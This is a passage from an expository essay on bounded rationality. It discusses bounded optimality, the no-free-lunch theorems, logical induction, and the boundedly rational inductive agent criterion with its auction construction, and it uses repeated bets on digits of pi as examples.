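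If some limits excuse an agent, a theory has to say which ones. The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that there is no privileged place to draw the line between limits that seem to excuse an agent, such as a small memory, and those that do not, such as overconfidence or a habit of using unreliable shortcuts. Thorstad draws it around the agent's cognitive architecture, the part of a mind that stays constant over time and across tasks. A person's working memory capacity is part of her architecture, but her choice of shortcut is not, because the same architecture could have run a better one. Russell and Subramanian draw a similar line in their definition of bounded optimality, which holds the machine fixed and lets the program vary.

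This still leaves two meanings of "can". Anyone with a working hand can open a combination safe in the sense that some sequence of movements within her power would open it. In another sense she cannot open it unless she knows the combination, because she doesn't know which movements to make. Similarly, a machine that could never compute the 10^100-th digit of pi can easily run a program that bets correctly on it. An agent can always meet the standard of bounded optimality if this only requires that a suitable program exist for its machine, but often cannot if someone must also be able to identify that program.

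A defender of the one-shot standard can reply that a criterion of right choice need not be a procedure for choosing. "Buy the shares that will rise most" is a correct criterion for a profitable purchase, though nobody can follow it as an instruction. Thorstad relies on a related distinction in his work on the paradoxes of bounded rationality, where he separately judges actions, ways of deliberating, and ways of choosing how to deliberate. In one puzzle he discusses, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad calls both their answer and the quick reasoning behind it irrational. Yet a person may have been rational not to check that reasoning, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort.

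So the premise holds in the weak sense, but in that sense it is no objection to bounded optimality. It would be an objection in the strong sense, which needs a separate argument. Thorstad's principle doesn't provide that argument, because it concerns what an agent's architecture can execute, and the program that makes the right bet on pi is trivial to execute.

### Programs that already contain the answer

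If the bet on the 10^100-th binary digit of pi is the agent's whole environment, then either the program that always takes the digit or the program that always takes the 0.6 earns exactly what a logically omniscient agent would. Bounded optimality requires the agent to run whichever program does so, and this requirement is no more helpful than expected utility theory's advice to compute the digit.

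The same holds for any question with a definite yes-or-no answer. For example, either "print yes" or "print no" is a program that correctly answers whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, and it finishes at once. The best way to use ten hours of computing time on the conjecture is therefore to run the correct program immediately, without doing any work to find the answer.

Adding more bets does not immediately remove the difficulty, because a program can store a list of answers. With 8 megabytes of memory, it can hold the digits for nearly 67 million bets. If half of these digits are 1, it earns an average of 0.8 per bet, since it collects 1 half the time and 0.6 otherwise. Now suppose there are *N* equally probable bets and the program has stored the digits for *k* of them. Taking the 0.6 in all the others, it earns an average of

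0.6 + 0.2 · *k*/*N*.

With a thousand times as many possible bets as stored digits, this is 0.6002, so the stored answers hardly matter. The demand for omniscience weakens only when the possible problems far outnumber the answers the program can store.

The premise is therefore true of single problems and short lists, but a defender of bounded optimality can decline to apply the standard to them. Thorstad takes a reason for this from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. His reason is that a method's success in a single instance is largely luck, so we should judge the method by its performance across an environment of similar problems.

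Another reply keeps the single bet but considers two environments, one for each value of the digit, even though one is mathematically impossible. The models of Lipman and of Halpern and Pass allow this. If each environment has a probability of one half, the best program declines the bet. Both replies avoid assuming omniscience, but they require probabilities.

### Which problems to average over

The probabilities can reverse the verdict. Suppose an agent faces many bets on digits of pi, each with 0.6 as the safe alternative. A formula describes the position of each digit, and the agent can't tell whether the digit is near enough to compute until it has tried for ten seconds, at a cost of 0.1. If the attempt succeeds, the agent earns 0.8 on average before the cost. If it fails, the agent takes the 0.6. With a share *s* of computable digits, a program that always tries earns

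0.8*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*) − 0.1 = 0.5 + 0.2*s*,

while a program that never tries earns 0.6. If 80% of the digits are computable, trying earns 0.66 and is better. If only 20% are, trying earns 0.54 and is worse. An observer who sees the agent spend ten seconds on a hopeless digit can't say whether its program is a good one without knowing *s*.

The computer scientist Sanmay Das raises this problem while defending bounded optimality in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (2006). He points out that the definition refers to the problems an agent can expect to face, and that it isn't obvious how to determine these. The designer's beliefs about them might be completely wrong. Das proposes judging agents by the problems they would meet if deployed in the real world. The best agent by this standard can look bad at each of its tasks. A general assistant that must hold conversations, order food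 and buy plane tickets has to divide its resources among them, so the best program for all these tasks together may not be the best for any one of them.

Thorstad holds that rationality, by its nature, depends on the environment. He cites Herbert Simon's image of a pair of scissors, whose blades are the agent's limits and the structure of its environment. The best-known heuristics all work well in some environments and poorly in others, so it makes little sense to ask whether a heuristic is rational without saying where the agent will use it.

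This reply shows that the dependence is not a defect, but it does not determine which environment to use. Thorstad's appeal to architecture settles which facts about the agent to hold fixed, but not whether to group the bet on pi with bets on remote digits, with all bets on mathematics, or with bets that strangers propose, where the other party may know something the agent doesn't. The best policy may differ among these classes. Critics of reliabilism have long raised the same difficulty, called the generality problem.

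The long-run standard also depends on a choice of this kind, because it applies relative to a set of hypotheses, which are the rules for choosing that the agent is willing to consider. Oesterheld and colleagues allow any set, such as all computable rules, all three-layer neural networks or all 8-megabyte programs. If the only rule that does well lies outside the set, an agent can meet the standard without ever testing that rule. Unlike the one-shot standard, however, the long-run standard can be stated without saying how probable each problem is. The premise that verdicts depend on a distribution is therefore a reason why someone with no idea which problems to expect might prefer the long-run standard, but it does not show that the one-shot standard is mistaken.

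### The cost of finding the best program

Das writes that even with an agreed set of expected problems, it will typically be impossible to design an agent that is provably boundedly optimal, because the design problem is itself intractable. Russell's proposal moves the burden of rationality from the agent to its designer, "but the burden still exists". But it seems more reasonable to Das to ask a designer to solve one optimization problem than to ask an agent to solve one for every decision.

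Das supports the claim with examples, not a theorem. In one, an agent called Mary makes 100 predictions. Each time, she sees some data, guesses whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and earns 1 if she is correct. In principle, she should start with a probability distribution over the possible relations between the data and the quantity, and revise it after each answer by Bayes' rule. Das thinks the full calculation would take too much computation. Of the many less demanding learning methods she could use, none is clearly better than the rest across domains, even if one specifies exactly how much computation she has.

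Das's other main example is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms without knowing how well each pays. An optimal method exists if the chances of each payoff never change and the agent discounts later rewards at a constant rate. The agent uses each arm's past rewards to calculate a number called the Gittins index, then pulls the arm with the highest index. Das reports that people hailed this discovery as almost miraculous, although the problem is easy compared with those that realistic agents face. If the chances change over time, or an adversary picks the payoffs, even defining "optimal" becomes hard.

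The claim also has counterexamples if it is meant to cover every agent. Russell and Subramanian argued that people can construct provably boundedly optimal programs, and they constructed such programs for the mail sorter. But that agent only ran fixed procedures in a fixed order. Das claims only that this "typically" holds, which is plausible, though unproved, for agents that must learn about a complicated world.

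Intractability would rule out bounded optimality as a standard only if a standard had to come with a method for satisfying it. Das himself rejects the conclusion of the reconstructed argument. He keeps bounded optimality as the goal and tells designers to use the best program known so far, as engineers do. He judges a program by whether people would choose it if they had to hand over control of their own behaviour in its domain.

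Das's approach lets one apply the standard without knowing the best program, because one can compare known programs. For example, if ones and zeros are equally common among remote digits of pi, a program that always bets on these digits does worse than one that always declines. Anyone who accepts that frequency can criticize the first program from its first round, because the difficulty of finding the best program for the machine doesn't excuse running one that is worse than a known alternative.

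Thorstad distinguishes two kinds of ideal. Robert Pasnau, a philosopher of knowledge, first describes the most perfect state that beings like us could reach, and then asks how much of it one may reasonably expect in ordinary life. Thorstad instead starts from a *normative standard*, which directly determines whether a belief or a way of thinking is rational, given the agent's architecture and environment. Bounded optimality is a normative standard because it ranks programs for a given machine, so it is more than an ideal to approach, even if nobody can find the optimum.

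Thorstad illustrates the difference with a person who has to say what kind of tree she sees in the distance. Her evidence makes it 70% likely to be a pine and 30% likely to be a birch, but she draws on this evidence by sampling from memory. If she relies on one sample, she says "pine" 70% of the time and is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. That probability rises to about 0.61 if she takes the majority of three samples, and to 0.70 if she surveys all her evidence. A single sample may still be the rational choice when time is short, even though it looks about as bad as possible compared with the perfect state, in which she consults everything she remembers. Going from one sample to three improves her accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points per extra sample, so one sample is better if the time each extra sample takes is worth more to her than that improvement. Here a one-shot standard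 picks out a definite choice that a limited mind can make.

### No method is best on every problem

The last premise has a short proof if "best on every problem" means as good on each problem as any program could be in ten hours. For every yes-or-no question, one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" immediately gives the right answer. A method that matched the best program on every question would therefore have to answer all of them correctly within ten hours. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program, however long it runs, can correctly tell for every program and input whether that program will eventually stop. So no such method exists, and Oesterheld and colleagues are right if this is what they mean by a theory that handles "any given problem".

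Writers on machine learning more often appeal to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which need more care because their strongest versions rest on a special assumption. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether her oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. If all the histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error rate of one half. David Wolpert, who introduced these theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

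The equivalence depends on the equal probabilities. Critics pointed out early on that learning is impossible under that distribution, because past mornings carry no information about the next one. Wolpert argued that anyone who favours a particular algorithm must show that the true distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must instead justify the uniform distribution, or any distribution over learning situations, and that he has not done so.

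A weaker theorem needs no such assumption. For any rule that maps data to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. Suppose that bowls of oatmeal differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two possibilities for each, so there are eight equally common kinds. A learner finds out whether each of four kinds is tasty and has to judge all eight. If every way of labelling the eight kinds as tasty or not is equally likely, the learner gets on average half of the four unseen kinds wrong, which is a quarter of all eight. So for at least one labelling, its error is a quarter or more, while a program that has this labelling stored makes no errors. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves its version this way, using the uniform distribution only as a step in the proof. It concludes that learning is impossible unless one restricts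 the class of hypotheses.

A parallel theorem concerns searching for a high value of an unknown function by sampling one point after another. It assumes that the search never samples the same point twice, which *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains as a way to leave out abilities of no interest. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search methods do equally well on average over a finite set of functions exactly when the functions are equally probable and the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that swapping a function's values among the points always gives a function in the set.

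Few sets meet the second condition. With two points and the values 0 and 1, there are 4 functions and 15 non-empty sets of them, of which 7 are closed under permutation. With four points, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives the exact condition for unequal probabilities: any two functions that take the same values equally often must be equally probable.

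These theorems treat an algorithm as a mapping from data to conclusions, however long it takes to run, so they are not about limits on computation and apply equally to an agent with unlimited computing power. They apply to the digits of pi only if one counts every sequence of digits as possible, including those that mathematics rules out. Most importantly, bounded optimality does not require a program to be best on every problem. The weaker theorem does not determine which program is best on average. Under Wolpert's uniform distribution, every program has the same expected error, so if expected error is the only criterion, every program is boundedly optimal.

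Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that some computable functions have no fastest program, a result known as a *speed-up theorem*. In one version, for any program that computes the function, another takes at most the square root of its running time on all but finitely many inputs. If the first takes a million steps on some large input, the second takes no more than a thousand, and a third improves on the second in the same way. Van Emde Boas's *Ten Years of Speedup* also surveys the phenomenon's "non-effectiveness", meaning that in general no mechanical procedure turns a program into the faster one.

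Blum's result would matter only for a machine that could hold programs of any length. A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be best. Blum showed that for some functions, every program has a faster alternative that takes at most the square root of its number of steps on all but finitely many inputs. If the value of an answer falls with every step, no program for such a function would be asymptotically boundedly optimal on the unlimited machine, because a constant factor in speed could not make up for a square root. But these functions were built for the proof, and the finitely many exceptions may include every input that an agent ever meets.

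The premise that no program is best on every problem is thus true, and it rules out a universal recipe for using ten hours of computing, but it does not count against a standard that ranks programs by their average results.

### Even odds on the first bet

Someone who accepts all this could still think that an agent should bet at even odds on a remote digit of pi the first time. A prior, the probability distribution an agent has before it sees any evidence, can cover mathematical claims as well as facts about the world. If it makes every sequence of digits equally probable, the agent gives each digit an even chance at once and takes the 0.6.

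The uniform prior, though, makes learning impossible. An agent with this prior would also bet at even odds on the binary digits of 1/3, which repeat 01 forever, even after seeing a million of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's observation that an agent with such a prior, extended to infinite sequences, is certain that no program can compute the sequence. This agent would be wrong about the digits of pi, which are computable.

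The agent can avoid this with a mixed prior. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to digits that behave like fair coin tosses, 1/4 to the pattern 0101… and 1/4 to the pattern 1010…. By symmetry, it gives the first digit an even chance of being 1. If the first ten digits are 0101010101, the probability of the first pattern rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5 · 2⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.998,

and the agent bets almost everything on the next digit being 0. If the first two digits are the same, it drops both patterns and keeps to even odds. An agent with little computing power can use this prior, and it can bet sensibly from the first round without losing the ability to learn.

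A bounded agent can bet at even odds immediately, but it is harder to establish that it must. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.9 that a remote digit is 1 breaks no rule of probability if its other beliefs are consistent with this one. The traditional objection is that without evidence one should treat all possibilities alike, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating the uniform distribution as an objectively correct prior.

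A better argument appeals to evidence. Before its first bet, an agent can quickly compute the first few thousand binary digits of pi, find about as many ones as zeros, and look for patterns. A starting probability of 0.9 is then hard to defend. Reasoning from early digits to much later digits is still induction, which another prior might not support, but every forecast from experience has this weakness. Oesterheld and colleagues are right that their criterion does not require an agent to start with even odds. Extending that claim to rationality in general requires a premise they do not supply, that no starting odds are more reasonable than others.

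### Choosing a program that learns

The reconstructed argument also raises a problem for its own conclusion. A bounded agent has to choose which learning program to install, and must make this single choice before the program has learned anything. If no standard could apply to such a choice, there would be no reason to install a good learner instead of a bad one. Suppose two programs both come to decline bets on unpredictable digits. One declines them from the start, while the other first accepts a thousand such bets and loses about 100 units of reward. Any sensible designer would prefer the first program, but a requirement that concerns only behavior in the limit doesn't distinguish between them.

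Das similarly complains that, with some exceptions, researchers have studied whether a learning algorithm eventually finds the true model of its environment and neglected the utility it gains in a limited time. Mary has only 100 predictions to make, and each mistake immediately loses her utility. Das wants designers to compare learning methods by expected utility, including the utility lost to exploration, which is a one-shot evaluation of a program that learns.

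Thorstad's separation of levels lets us judge both that a designer chose a learning program rationally and that the program made a bad first bet. Oesterheld and colleagues can accept this if they offer their criterion as a description of good learning, not as advice on which learner to install. A designer who can't assign probabilities to the agent's future problems may also have good reason to want a guarantee that holds for every sequence of them. But that is a reason to choose a certain kind of program at the outset, so it supports the long-run standard only through a judgment about a single choice.

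## Agents that learn which advice to trust

A long-run standard has to specify what an agent must learn from a sequence of decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a criterion that does this, inspired partly by *logical induction*, an earlier theory about beliefs.

### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language. It revises these probabilities each day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. The paper treats P_n(φ), the probability of statement φ on day *n*, as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Anyone may buy or sell shares at that price.

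A *trader* is a strategy for choosing what to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not, judging by what the theorem prover has established at each point. For example, suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk, and from then on its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, where a trader is efficient if computing its orders for day *n* takes time polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every theorem prover.

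This requirement is weaker than the classical one in the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that only a logically omniscient agent can meet the classical requirement. In the weaker version, the bookmaker has limited computing power too.

Suppose that no efficient strategy for choosing remote decimal digits of pi can find a 7 more than one time in ten. A logical inductor's first few probabilities may be anything, but it learns to give such a digit about a 10% chance of being 7 long before anyone computes it. Its probabilities act as prices for shares that pay $1 if the digit is 7. Roughly, if the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could keep profiting by buying shares worth 10 cents on average.

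Abram Demski, a co-author of the BRIA theory, has remarked that a good notion of approximation can make the ideal it was meant to approximate less important. He had earlier designed an ideal set of probabilities for logical statements, intending it to be approximated. The logical induction criterion is defined without such an ideal. It limits how much traders can gain, and Garrabrant and colleagues use this limit to prove that the prices converge to logically consistent probabilities.

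Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm impractical, and it does not make decisions. An agent could choose by maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, but Oesterheld and colleagues report that this fails unless the agent randomizes, because it is hard to determine what reward an untaken option would have given. Their own criterion uses only the rewards that the agent receives.

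### Promises, estimates and tests

In each round *t*, the agent chooses one option from a finite set and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate e_t of that reward. It aims for the highest reward in the current round, regardless of how its choice affects later rounds.

The agent has a set **H** of hypotheses. A hypothesis is any rule that, in each round, returns one option and a number p_t, also between 0 and 1. The option is called its recommendation, and the number is called its promised reward. Oesterheld and colleagues usually choose a function *g* and let **H** contain every hypothesis that some program computes in time O(*g*(*t*)), meaning at most a constant multiple of *g*(*t*). They call these hypotheses *efficiently computable*.

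Their first condition is *no overestimation*. The average

(1/*T*) · Σ (e_t − r_t), summed over rounds 1 to *T*,

must be at most 0 in the limit. For any margin, however small, the average must eventually stay below that margin.

The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in every round in which p_t > e_t. To justify rejecting it again and again, the agent needs a *test set* M for the hypothesis, consisting of rounds in which it chose the option that the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's *record* up to round *T* is

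R_T = Σ (r_t − p_t), summed over the rounds *t* ≤ *T* in M.

The agent *covers* the hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or if the record goes to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects it. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) is an agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in **H**.

A few bad results are therefore not enough to reject a hypothesis forever. If a hypothesis promises 0.5 but delivers 0.4 in each of its first hundred tests and exactly 0.5 from then on, its record falls to −10 and stays there, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it. The agent also doesn't have to test every hypothesis. If two options give rewards of 1/3 and 2/3, an agent that estimates it will get 2/3 can ignore a hypothesis that recommends the first option and correctly promises 1/3.

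An agent can satisfy either condition alone without choosing well. It never overestimates if it always estimates 0, and it covers every hypothesis if it always estimates 1, because no promise can exceed 1. When both conditions hold, coverage raises the agent's estimates to the level of any promise that holds up in tests, and the agent then avoids overestimating only if its average reward matches those estimates.

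### A new digit of pi in every round

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the criterion by repeating the bet on pi with a new digit each time. In round *t*, the agent chooses between a payment equal to the 2^*t*-th binary digit of pi and a sure payment of x_t. The digit's position passes 10^100 in round 333, but the example assumes that the environment can still compute the digit and pay the agent. Suppose that half of these digits are 1 and that the agent cannot predict them better than chance. It should then choose the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the sure payment when x_t is above 1/2.

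If the agent only has to avoid overestimating its rewards, it can choose however it likes. For example, it could always take the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which average 1/2, the same as its average reward.

We can add a hypothesis that always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x_t. The payment always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record is 0 on any test set, and the agent can't justify rejecting it forever. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least x_t, and since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least x_t on average. But it could do this by always taking the sure payment, even when that is only 0.2.

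We can rule this out by adding a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2, say 0.49. If the agent kept rejecting this hypothesis, it would have to test it infinitely often. The agent cannot predict which digits are zeros, so the digits in those tests average 1/2. The record therefore rises by 0.01 per test on average and goes to infinity. Endless rejection is again impossible, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. If **H** contains such hypotheses with promises arbitrarily close to 1/2, the estimates must in the limit be at least 1/2.

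The margin ε is necessary. With a promise of exactly 1/2, the record would behave like the running total of a fair gambling game, which keeps reaching new lows. An agent could then satisfy the definition of coverage by rejecting the hypothesis only when the record reached a new low.

In the limit, then, the agent must estimate at least the larger of 1/2 and x_t, and it must earn that much on average. Suppose the sure payment alternates between 0.2 and 0.6. The agent must then average at least 0.55, which is more than it would get by always taking the sure payment (0.4) or always taking the digit (0.5). If it cannot predict the digits, it can reach 0.55 only by taking the digit when the payment is 0.2 and the payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the payment is always 0.6, the agent must eventually decline nearly every digit.

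This derivation needs a hypothesis with a modest promise. Suppose that the sure payment is always 0.2, and that the only hypothesis that recommends the digit promises 1. An agent could take the 0.2 in almost every round and test the digit ever more rarely, and that hypothesis's record would fall by 1/2 per test on average. This agent would be a BRIA for the two hypotheses, although the advice it rejected would have earned it 0.5 a round. A rich class, such as all efficiently computable hypotheses, avoids this problem because it also contains hypotheses that give the same advice but promise less.

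### Why advice must come with a promise

A simpler theory would leave out promises and have the agent follow whichever rule has earned the most on average. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to the *law of effect* in psychology, which says that animals tend to repeat responses that were followed by satisfaction. Because situations rarely repeat exactly, they apply the law to general policies for choosing instead of single responses. They find that the law can then favour a bad policy, because a policy's average earnings depend on when the agent tests it.

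In their example, the agent chooses from a set of numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the number it chooses. One policy always takes the largest number. Another takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. Suppose odd rounds offer 0.1 and 0.4, while even rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9. The first policy would earn 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, averaging 0.65, and the second would earn 0.4 and 0.6, averaging 0.5. But if the agent tests the first policy only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, it observes averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and prefers the second policy.

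Adding promises corrects this mistake. If the first policy comes with a promise of the largest number on offer, its record is 0 whichever rounds the agent tests it in. The agent can't keep rejecting this policy in even rounds, so it must eventually estimate at least 0.9 in those rounds and at least 0.4 in odd rounds, and earn at least 0.65 on average.

Another option is to require the agent to test both policies under the same conditions, but nobody knows in advance which conditions matter. Oesterheld and colleagues note that for any deterministic schedule of tests, some sequence of problems makes the schedule biased. Random tests, as in a randomized controlled trial, would avoid this bias, but they require a source of randomness that is independent of the problems.

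Even with promises, an agent can still test a hypothesis in unrepresentative rounds. Suppose an option pays 0.1 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, and a hypothesis recommends it with a constant promise of 0.4, which is less than the average payoff of 0.5. If the agent tests this hypothesis only in odd rounds, the record falls by 0.3 per test, and the agent may reject it forever. If another hypothesis recommends the same option but promises 0.1 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, its record won't fall, whichever rounds the agent tests it in. The criterion therefore protects an agent from biased tests only if **H** contains hypotheses whose promises reflect the relevant differences between rounds.

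### Building a BRIA with an auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The agent keeps a number called *wealth* for each hypothesis, which starts at 0. A round has four steps:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
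3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an *allowance*, a small addition to its wealth.

Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, so that it can always return to the auction after losing its wealth. But the total allowance paid to all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds so far, must go to 0. Both conditions hold if hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*t* · *i*²) in round *t*.

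A small example has a sure payment of 0.6 in every round and two hypotheses. The "sure" hypothesis recommends this payment and promises 0.6. The "digit" hypothesis recommends the 2^*t*-th binary digit of pi and always promises 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both receive an allowance of 1/*t* in round *t*, and let the digit hypothesis win the tie in round 1. With the actual digits, counted from the first place after the binary point, the auction begins as follows:

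| Round | Sure hypothesis's bid | Digit hypothesis's bid | Agent takes | Reward | Digit hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | digit | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | digit | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | sure 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | digit | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | digit | 0 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.45 | sure 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.62 | digit | 0 | 0.14 |
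| 8 | 0.60 | 0.14 | sure 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

In round 2, the digit hypothesis has enough wealth to bid all that it promises. The digit is 0, so it loses its bid of 1 and has only the new allowance of 0.5 left, which is too little to outbid the sure hypothesis in round 3. In round 4 it bids 0.83 and the digit is 1, so it has enough wealth to bid 1 again in round 5. The sure hypothesis pays 0.6 and receives 0.6 whenever it wins, so it can bid 0.6 in every round after the first.

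After its loss in round 7, the digit hypothesis can't bid enough to win again until round 13, when its wealth has grown to 0.65. By the end of round 12, the agent has earned 5.2, compared with 7.2 if it had taken the sure payment every time. The agent never stops testing the hypothesis, but the tests become rare. After the first round, the hypothesis has to bid at least 0.6 to win. If the digits behave like fair coin tosses, it loses at least 0.1 per test on average, and only its allowances can replace what it loses. These allowances total about 7.5 over the first 1,000 rounds and 14.4 over the first million, so the agent tests the digit, on average, in at most about 80 of the first 1,000 rounds and 150 of the first million.

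Theorem 1 generalizes the construction. Suppose that a program can list the hypotheses in **H**, and that each of them is computable in time O(*g*(*t*)), where *g* grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *t*. Then for every sequence of decision problems and rewards, the auction produces a BRIA that covers **H** and runs in time

O(*g*(*t*) · *q*(*t*)),

where *q* may be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, provided that it is itself computable in time O(*g*(*t*)).

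The proof that the agent does not overestimate is a matter of accounting. A hypothesis cannot bid more than its wealth, so its wealth never falls below 0. When the agent's estimate exceeds its reward, the winning hypothesis loses the difference. All such losses, minus all gains, must come out of the allowances, and therefore

Σ (e_t − r_t) ≤ total allowances paid up to round *T*.

Dividing by *T* gives an average that goes to 0. With allowances of 1/(*t* · *i*²), the allowances for the first 1,000 rounds total at most about 12.3, so the average overestimate is at most about 0.012. In the small auction above, the estimates in the first 12 rounds exceed the rewards by a total of 2.45, while the allowances total 6.2, and the two hypotheses still hold the difference as wealth.

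For coverage, the agent uses the rounds that a hypothesis wins as its test set. A hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often must also win infinitely often. If it won only finitely many rounds, its allowances after the last win would eventually raise its wealth above 1, and from then on it could bid its full promise. Since the agent's estimate is the winning bid, the estimate could never again be lower than that promise, which contradicts the assumption that this happens infinitely often.

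It remains to show that its record justifies the rejections. In any round in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, its wealth must be less than its promise, and so less than 1, or it would have bid its full promise. Since bids never exceed promises, its wealth is at least its allowances so far plus its record. Therefore

record < 1 − (allowances so far).

The allowances grow without limit, so the record goes to minus infinity over the rounds in which the hypothesis is rejected. By the end of round 7 in the example, the digit hypothesis has promised 1 five times and delivered it only once, so its record is −4.

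If **H** is infinite, the agent can't run every hypothesis in every round. The auction therefore admits hypotheses gradually. Hypothesis number *i* gets no allowance until some later round, so its wealth is 0 until then and the agent can leave it out of the calculation. The factor *q*(*t*) covers the growing number of hypotheses the agent has to run and their differing speeds.

### What a BRIA must earn

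The remaining theorems hold for every BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses, whether or not it uses an auction. Theorem 3 concerns options with a guaranteed payoff. Suppose that in every round the agent could choose an option a_t that pays at least L_t, and that efficient programs can identify the option and compute L_t. Then, in the limit,

(1/*T*) · Σ r_t ≥ (1/*T*) · Σ L_t.

The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends a_t and promises L_t. Since a_t always yields a reward of at least L_t, the hypothesis's record is never negative, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least L_t, and its rewards must match those estimates on average.

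Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money. If the agent can always take L_t instead of betting, then in the long run nobody can lead it into bets that leave it with less on average. Unlike the limit on a trader's profit in logical induction, this guarantee does not limit the agent's total loss. In the small auction, the total loss from testing the digit keeps growing, although the average loss per round goes to 0.

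A similar theorem holds for lotteries. If the payoffs of a_t are independent random draws with efficiently computable expected values μ_t, then with probability 1 a BRIA earns at least the average of the μ_t in the limit. When every option is such a lottery, a BRIA therefore learns to do what expected utility theory recommends, even though it doesn't assign probabilities itself.

Theorem 4 extends this to payoffs that only look random to an agent with limited computing power, such as remote digits of pi. This requires a definition of randomness relative to computing time. A sequence y_t is *random with means μ_t* for programs that run in time O(*h*(*t*)) if no such program can pick out a biased subsequence in advance. More exactly, for every infinite set S of rounds that such a program can select from the information available at the time, the average of

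y_t − μ_t over the rounds in S up to *T*

must go to 0 as *T* grows. This is a version of a definition named after Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church, with the added limit on time. The sequence 010101… has an average of 1/2 but is not random in this sense, because a simple program can select the even positions, where every digit is 1. The binary digits of pi are not random for programs with unlimited time, which can compute each digit and select the ones. They may well be random for programs that can't compute them in time.

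Suppose the agent runs in time O(*h*(*t*)) and covers all efficiently computable hypotheses. Suppose also that the payoffs it receives when it chooses a_t are random for O(*h*(*t*)) programs, with efficiently computable means μ_t. By Theorem 4, in the limit,

(1/*T*) · Σ r_t ≥ (1/*T*) · Σ μ_t.

As in the repeated bet on pi, the proof uses hypotheses that recommend a_t and promise μ_t − ε. If the agent tests such a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's payoffs exceed its promises by an average of ε per test. Its record eventually stays positive, so the agent can't reject it forever.

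The payoffs have to be random relative to the time available to the agent, not just to the hypotheses, because the agent chooses when to test each hypothesis. An agent that could predict the digits of pi might test the digit hypothesis only when the digit was 0, and so give it a bad record. If no hypothesis in **H** could predict the digits, the agent might then turn down the digit options for a sure 0.2 and still meet the criterion. The theorem rules out this kind of biased testing by assuming that the agent can't predict the payoffs.

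Theorem 4 uses a weak definition of randomness. For payoffs of 0 and 1 with a mean of 1/2, Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same result with a definition due to Claus-Peter Schnorr, under which a sequence is random if no efficient gambler, betting on each digit at even odds, can increase its capital without limit. An agent that unjustifiably rejected the digit would identify rounds in which too many digits were 0, and a gambler could bet on 0 in those rounds. If only 45% of the tested digits were 1, a gambler that staked a tenth of its capital on 0 each time would have about 150 times its original capital after 1,000 tests. Since no efficient gambler can continue doing this indefinitely on a random sequence, the agent cannot have such grounds for rejection.

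### Why the agent must be slower than its hypotheses

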